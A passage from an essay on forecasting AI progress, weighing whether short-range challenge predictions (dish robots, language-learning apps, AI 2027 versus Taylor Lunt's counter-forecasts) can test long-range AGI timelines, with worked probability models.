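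Accuracy also depends on what is being forecast. Panels have most often underestimated progress on benchmarks, which consist of short, clearly marked tasks that AI companies can work on directly. Famous predictions more often concern jobs, whole professions or intelligence in general, which also depend on reliability, cost and how fast employers change. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents were close on several benchmarks but expected far more public concern about AI than there was. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. Revenue is an exception, since it measures what customers paid for but grew faster than even AI Digest's enthusiastic readers expected.

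A challenge question asks for a specific feat and usually allows any method, so most answers resemble benchmark forecasts more than forecasts about the economy. Someone who wants to be 95% confident that AI will not reach a given score in mathematics or programming should therefore choose a score well above the one that first seems safe. The record gives less reason to add such a margin for physical tasks. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but according to Alexander it still could not do so in 2023.

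## What a two-year answer shows about distant AI

A panellist who was wrong about Winograd schemas could still have been right that AGI was decades away. Yudkowsky thought the two questions were connected, but his argument rests on how hard the panel found his question, not on whether its answers came true. It runs roughly like this:

1. The panellists were confident that nobody would build AGI for at least ten years.
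2. Only a model of AI progress that can rule things out ten years ahead would justify that confidence.
3. Such a model could also rule out much weaker things two years ahead.
4. Somebody with such a model would have those two-year predictions ready.
5. The panellists fell silent, and only two of them answered, tentatively.
6. So their confidence did not come from such a model.

The panellists' silence is weak evidence by itself, because finding an answer takes time and giving one can damage a reputation. If they had spent a free afternoon thinking and still couldn't rule out anything unimpressive, the argument would depend on whether a model of AI progress that rules out AGI for ten years must also rule out lesser feats for two.

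### Ruling out the whole without ruling out a part

A panellist who is 95% sure that nobody will build AGI in ten years must be at least as sure that nobody will build it in two. But Yudkowsky asked about lesser feats, such as putting away the dishes. If an AGI could do that, then ruling out a dish robot within two years also rules out AGI within two years, but the converse doesn't hold. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance in that time can consistently give the dish robot any chance from 1% to 100%.

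A sceptic can have a detailed model behind her long-range confidence and still be unable to name one ability that she is very confident AI will lack in two years. Suppose she thinks AGI needs ten abilities that AI now lacks. She expects each to take ten years on average, with a constant chance of arriving every year, independently of the others. Each ability then has a 63% chance of arriving within ten years, so the chance that all ten arrive is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. She is therefore 99% sure that there will be no AGI within ten years, but only 82% sure that AI will still lack any particular ability in two years, which is too low for "very confident".

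Yudkowsky could fairly answer that she should name a feat that needs two of the abilities. She is 97% sure that AI won't have both in two years, so her model predicts that something well short of AGI won't happen, and she ought to find it eventually. Her 99% also depends on the abilities arriving independently. If one new method would supply all ten together, she should be only 37% sure that AGI is more than ten years away. The training method behind o1 raised scores in science and mathematics at the same time, so she needs some reason to think that her ten abilities won't arrive together.

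This leaves a weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument. Given time, confident sceptics should be able to describe some combination of abilities that they expect AI to lack in two years. Those who can't after a week probably have no detailed model. That would mean they should be less sure about the date of AGI, but not that AGI is near. Yudkowsky wrote that most claims that AGI is near don't come from models either.

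### How many dates fit the same two-year forecast

Suppose that AGI has a constant chance of arriving until it does arrive, and that the mean wait is 20 years. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is then

1 − *e*^(−*t*/20).

This gives a 9.5% chance that AGI arrives within two years and a 39% chance that it arrives within ten. The chance reaches 50% at about 14 years. This median wait is shorter than the mean because some of the possible waits are very long. So a person can be 90% confident that AGI won't arrive within two years and still think it more likely than not within 14.

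The chance may not be constant. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) argues that AGI probably needs significant new ideas about intelligence, and that some can only come after others. He suggests starting from Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes to complete several steps in sequence when each has a constant chance of finishing. The table compares some cases.

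| Steps still needed | Mean wait | Chance within two years | Chance within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 years | 9.5% | 39% | 14 years |
| Two | 20 years | 1.8% | 26% | 17 years |
| Four | 20 years | 0.08% | 14% | 18 years |
| One | 40 years | 4.9% | 22% | 28 years |
| One | 95 years | 2.1% | 10% | 66 years |

Every forecaster in these rows can be 90% confident that AGI won't arrive within two years, even though their median waits range from 14 to 66 years. Only the forecaster in the last row can be as confident that it won't arrive within ten years.

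In October 2025 a forum writer made a far stronger claim, putting the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. At a constant rate, this implies a mean wait of at least 7,000 years. If AGI instead needs four steps in sequence, the same probability implies a mean wait of only about 65 years. The forecast can therefore come from an absurd model or a fairly ordinary one. Asking the writer which steps are missing would reveal more than asking about dishwashers.

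A constant rate also means that the expected wait never shrinks, which one forum commenter illustrated with a twenty-sided die. If someone rolls it until it shows a 1, the average wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the final roll. A forecaster who says "twenty years" every year, including the last one, might therefore have had the right model throughout. This makes it harder to distinguish such a forecaster from someone who just repeats a comfortable number.

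### Climate without weather

A reader of Mowshowitz's reply objected that people can forecast the climate without being able to forecast the weather. Mowshowitz thought it was not obvious that long-range predictions about AI depend on short-range ones, or even that the long-range ones are harder.

The comparison works because climate is an average. Suppose the temperature on a summer's day in some town typically differs from normal by 5°C. Over 30 summers of 90 days, the average would differ by only about 0.1°C if the days were independent. Real days aren't independent, so the difference is larger, but most of the day-to-day variation still cancels, so forecasters can predict how the average will change as the atmosphere traps more heat.

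Some quantities in AI behave like this. A person could extrapolate the computing power that companies use for training, or an index of many test scores, without knowing which task AI will be able to do next. But the arrival of AGI is a single event, so there is nothing to average. To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster must also decide what level of the trend corresponds to AGI, and nobody has built an AGI to check that against. Climate scientists, by contrast, can run their models on past decades and compare the results with the temperature record.

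The reply therefore works only for panellists who have some long-range model, such as a trend in computing power or a count of missing ideas. Some forecasts rest partly on a model and partly on a guess, as Benson-Tilsen's does. He gives AGI a 3 to 10% chance within about 10 to 15 years and puts the median at around 2075, but he dislikes giving such numbers because they combine things he has models of with things he doesn't. For example, he has no idea how many people will be doing original AI research in 15 years.

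### Feats that may not lead to general AI

We would learn little about AGI from short-range forecasts if the feats in them required no general intelligence. Mowshowitz lists many reasons someone might expect AGI to be far off, such as that it needs major insights, that its problems get exponentially harder, or that it won't come from machine learning at all. On most of these views, he writes, we learn more from a new achievement about how hard that problem was than about how fast AI is progressing. Go and two-player poker, for example, turned out to be easier than people had thought.

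He also describes watching two well-informed people try to work out why they disagreed about timelines. They raised many questions, but short-term predictions never came up. This was only one conversation, but the two evidently had models of some kind.

One commenter replied that a sceptic can explain away every achievement by calling the problem easier than expected, and that a view which no achievement could change is hard to test. The commenter added that the view becomes inconsistent if failures still count in its favour. This follows from the rules of probability. Let *A* be AGI by 2040 and *x* a feat that AI might achieve in the next two years. Then

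P(*A*) = P(*x*) P(*A* given *x*) + P(not *x*) P(*A* given not *x*).

Suppose a sceptic gives *A* a 20% chance and *x* a 10% chance. If a failure on *x* would lower her estimate for *A* to 18%, a success must raise it to 38%, because 0.1 × 38% + 0.9 × 18% = 20%. If she thinks *x* has nothing to do with AGI, she can consistently stay at 20% either way, but then she can't cite robots' trouble with dishes as a reason to expect AGI late.

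A sceptic can reasonably say that one problem was easier than expected. But if she says this about five unlikely feats in a row, her sense of which problems are hard must be unreliable, and she is presumably using the same sense to judge how far away AGI is. Benson-Tilsen accepts half of the commenter's point. He thinks people who see impressive behaviour from an LLM should conclude both that the LLM is surprisingly general and that the behaviour needed less general intelligence than they had believed.

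### An answer that isn't a task

When people ask Benson-Tilsen for the least impressive thing AI won't be able to do by some year, he gives answers such as "make lots of original interesting math concepts". They object that this is among the most impressive things people do. He replies that he expects AI to lack many abilities more ordinary than this for some decades, such as picking up little knacks or finding a way of looking at a situation that makes sense of it. These aren't tasks, so he doesn't give them as answers. It would be nonsense to say that AI can't learn knacks, since it can learn some. He chose mathematics because mathematicians are supposed to turn vague ideas into explicit definitions, so people can see when a would-be mathematician fails to produce any.

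He also expects AI to manage most tasks soon if they are stereotyped and fairly easy, with clear feedback and plenty of examples. Most tasks that somebody could name in answer to a challenge question are of this kind. If he is right, the answers come from the area where AI is strongest, and a sceptic who is right about AGI could lose one such forecast after another, just as a sceptic who is wrong would.

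Others in the discussion doubted that "interesting" meant much in Benson-Tilsen's answer. One thought LLMs were already creative in ordinary ways, since they can write stories and suggest baby names or recipes. This person attributed their weakness in research to trouble with large, messy projects, and expected that by the time AI could write papers of a given quality, people would have raised their standard for an interesting one. Benson-Tilsen agreed that his answer was hard to put in a form people could grade.

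Another participant offered a counterexample, the "*n*-cohesive ring", which GPT-3 had apparently invented about three years earlier. A ring is a system of numbers that one can add and multiply, and it is *n*-cohesive if, for every prime *p* that divides its characteristic, *p*ⁿ divides the number of its invertible elements. For example, the integers modulo 9 have characteristic 9 and six invertible elements. They form a 1-cohesive ring but not a 2-cohesive one, because 3 divides 6 but 9 doesn't. The person who published the definition found it somewhat interesting. Others asked whether it was a fluke, and why nobody could point to a better example from a newer model.

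Around the end of 2024, a reader of Benson-Tilsen's post pressed him for forecasts that other people could judge. He offered three things that AI wouldn't do soon:

- come up on its own with many concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as human ones
- do insightful science on its own
- match the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data

He immediately saw a loophole in the last of these. Someone could train a small model on the internal activity of a large one and claim to have used very little data. If he then called the result irrelevant, people would accuse him of moving the goalposts, which he said was why he found the question frustrating.

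Another reader suggested a stricter test, in which an AI solves over 95% of IMO problems without seeing any human mathematics, starting only from the basic axioms of set theory. Benson-Tilsen thought that this would be "really crazy to see" and was tempted to adopt it as his standard example. His confidence depended on the feat being so impressive. He was much less sure about a version in which the AI only had to solve 25% of the problems, or prove one famous theorem, because he couldn't tell how much of that work needed new concepts.

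He also argues that people constantly rely on judgments that no bettor would call well defined, such as whether a defendant acted with intent. That is true, but courts don't leave the verdict to either party. Mathematicians could likewise judge his forecast about mathematics by rating a mix of definitions from AI systems and recent papers without knowing which were which. The manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 might supply some of the AI definitions, though a valid proof of an old problem need not contain a new concept.

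### A language course by the end of 2026

The forum question about what LLMs won't be able to do by the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 drew a more practical answer. For 2026, the respondent named the language-learning app described by Benjamin Hoffman, in *LLMs for language learning*, and appears to be Hoffman himself. (He also named the nonsense that LLMs gave him when he asked for basic information, which is too vague to grade.)

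Hoffman wanted an app for beginners that was strictly better than the best audio courses. It should introduce words and grammar in a logical order, use only sentences that make sense, and repeat old words in new combinations at growing intervals. It should also adjust the lessons when a learner pauses or stops for a few weeks. Ideally, it would listen to conversations around the learner and teach the words that came up. He thought AI wasn't good enough to do this well without a huge amount of work by experts.

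The deadline is less than three months away, and some of the parts already exist. In Hoffman's design, an ordinary program asks an LLM for sentences limited to words the learner knows, plus a few new ones. *SRS-Stories* (Kamzela, Lango and Dušek, 2025) did something very similar with stories. A program listed any unfamiliar words in the LLM's story, and the LLM tried to replace them, up to five times. For lower-intermediate learners of English, the simplest method left 0.64% of the words unfamiliar, or about four words in a 578-word story. A method that had the LLM plan the story first left almost none.

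The results were worse for the words the learner was supposed to pick up. Each should have appeared at least three times, but the two methods averaged 1.9 and 2.7. In Chinese, the simplest method left out about four-fifths of the new words, though other versions included most of them. Kamzela and colleagues mostly used a 2024 model, had another LLM rate the stories, and didn't test whether anyone learned from them. They also found that stories for beginners were harder to write, because the LLM had fewer words to work with.

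*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs on about 1,000 tasks in the teaching of English, such as designing lessons and assessing students. The best model scored 85.5%, but the large models scored only 70 to 73% on the hard tasks. Knight and Edgell (2026) report in *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?* that the models did noticeably worse when the students were younger or less proficient. The models are thus again weaker with beginners, the people Hoffman had in mind. The benchmark doesn't test a series of exchanges with a learner, which his app would need to handle.

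Duolingo, the best-known language app, uses AI heavily, but it isn't a clean test of what an LLM could do, because users' complaints are about what the company chose to build. Its chief executive says that AI helped it create ten times as many course units as two years earlier, while some paying users complained that the lessons had got worse, according to *How Duolingo’s reaction to artificial intelligence illustrates the technology’s double-edged potential* (Reynolds Center, 2026). After a course upgrade, some learners found that the app treated words they had never seen as already learned (*Duolingo’s big course upgrade is making some learners feel lost*, Android Authority, 2026). That breaks Hoffman's rule about logical order, but nobody in the article blames AI. In *I tried Duolingo for the first time in a year* (Velasco, 2026), a returning user complains about adverts and features that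 have nothing to do with languages.

No product seems to meet all of Hoffman's conditions, so his forecast will probably hold if "solved" means that people can use such an app. It is less likely to hold if "solved" only means that LLMs are good enough for somebody to build one. A commenter on the forum copy of Hoffman's *LLMs for language learning* thought the obstacle was tedious work, not a lack of ability. Another commenter was already learning Macedonian with ChatGPT and Claude. They made occasional errors and adapted well within a conversation, but had no good way to remember the learner's weaknesses between conversations.

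Hoffman had offered the app as something that could change his mind about LLMs, but his mind changed at least partly for another reason. In a later comment, apparently from spring 2026, he wrote that LLMs connected to other software could now do useful research for him that hadn't existed in that form anywhere on the public internet. He had previously thought it implausible that AI agents would become as general as people, and now thought it "plausible but unlikely". His challenge answer may well turn out to be right, but he has already revised the view it was meant to test.

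### The same question for people who expect AGI soon

Anyone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within two years must give at least a 50% chance to every lesser feat that an AGI could perform. A forecast of AGI in fifty years implies nothing comparable about lesser feats, so a two-year question is a better test of someone who expects AGI in two years than of someone who expects it in fifty. It is not a better test of someone who expects AGI in ten years, because that view may also imply little about the next two.

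Critics can make Yudkowsky's mistake in reverse. Alexander thinks AI might be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI. A reader argued that this meant 5% of jobs a year, so Alexander should be willing to bet on a fall in employment almost at once. But if the share doubled every year and reached 50% in the tenth, it would be only about 0.2% after two years. The reader conceded that the rate would probably accelerate.

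The *AI 2027* scenario makes more specific claims. Alexander, who worked on it, said that he and his colleagues wanted it to be detailed enough for people to call it totally wrong and write their own. The programmer Taylor Lunt did so in 2025 in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. The table lists claims from the scenario as Lunt reports them, Lunt's own claims, and two claims from forum discussions.

| Claim | Source | Deadline |
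|---|---|---|
| AI programmers are better than any human | *AI 2027* | March 2027 |
| LLMs carry their reasoning from step to step in a form other than text | *AI 2027* | March 2027 |
| A game of 2025 quality takes one month to make | *AI 2027* | July 2027 |
| AI combines results from the whole mathematical literature to solve open problems | Forum commenter, 2025 | October 2027 |
| LLMs still reason in text | Lunt | End of 2027 |
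| AI doesn't outperform most programmers or AI researchers | Lunt | End of 2027 |
| People broadly agree that LLMs are reaching a plateau | Lunt | End of 2027 |
| LLMs can't write consistently in idiomatic Elizabethan English | Respondent to the forum question | End of 2030 |

Lunt and *AI 2027* contradict each other about programmers and about reasoning in text, so those claims will be the most useful to check. Other predictions on Lunt's list are nearly impossible to prove wrong. He says that LLMs will still make basic mistakes that no five-year-old would make, and a single silly mistake could prove him right. He also expects that AI won't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, he will have to call it unimportant or accidental, or admit that he was wrong.

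A failed claim should count more heavily against short timelines if the people who made it were more confident. Suppose someone with a short timeline gives the one-month game a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the odds move towards the sceptic by a factor of 2.25 (90/40). If it does, they move the other way by a factor of six. The absence of AGI by 2027 would be weaker evidence. Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance by then, so if a sceptic gives it 2%, its absence would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.3 (98/75).

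Lunt's main complaint about *AI 2027* is that its calculations rest only on intuition, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about the panel. Lunt's example is the step from AI systems that match the best human researchers to far better ones. In the scenario's forecast, this step would take people 19 years, but AI would shorten it to a few months by making research 25 times as fast. He asks why the speedup should be 25 times and not 2.5. The step would take about nine months at 25 times the speed, but more than seven years at 2.5 times. He admits that his own forecasts are guesses too.

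If superhuman AI programmers appear in March 2027, the scenario will deserve great credit for its forecast. But their arrival won't show whether the right multiplier for the later step is 25 or 2.5, and when the far better researchers arrive depends heavily on that multiplier.
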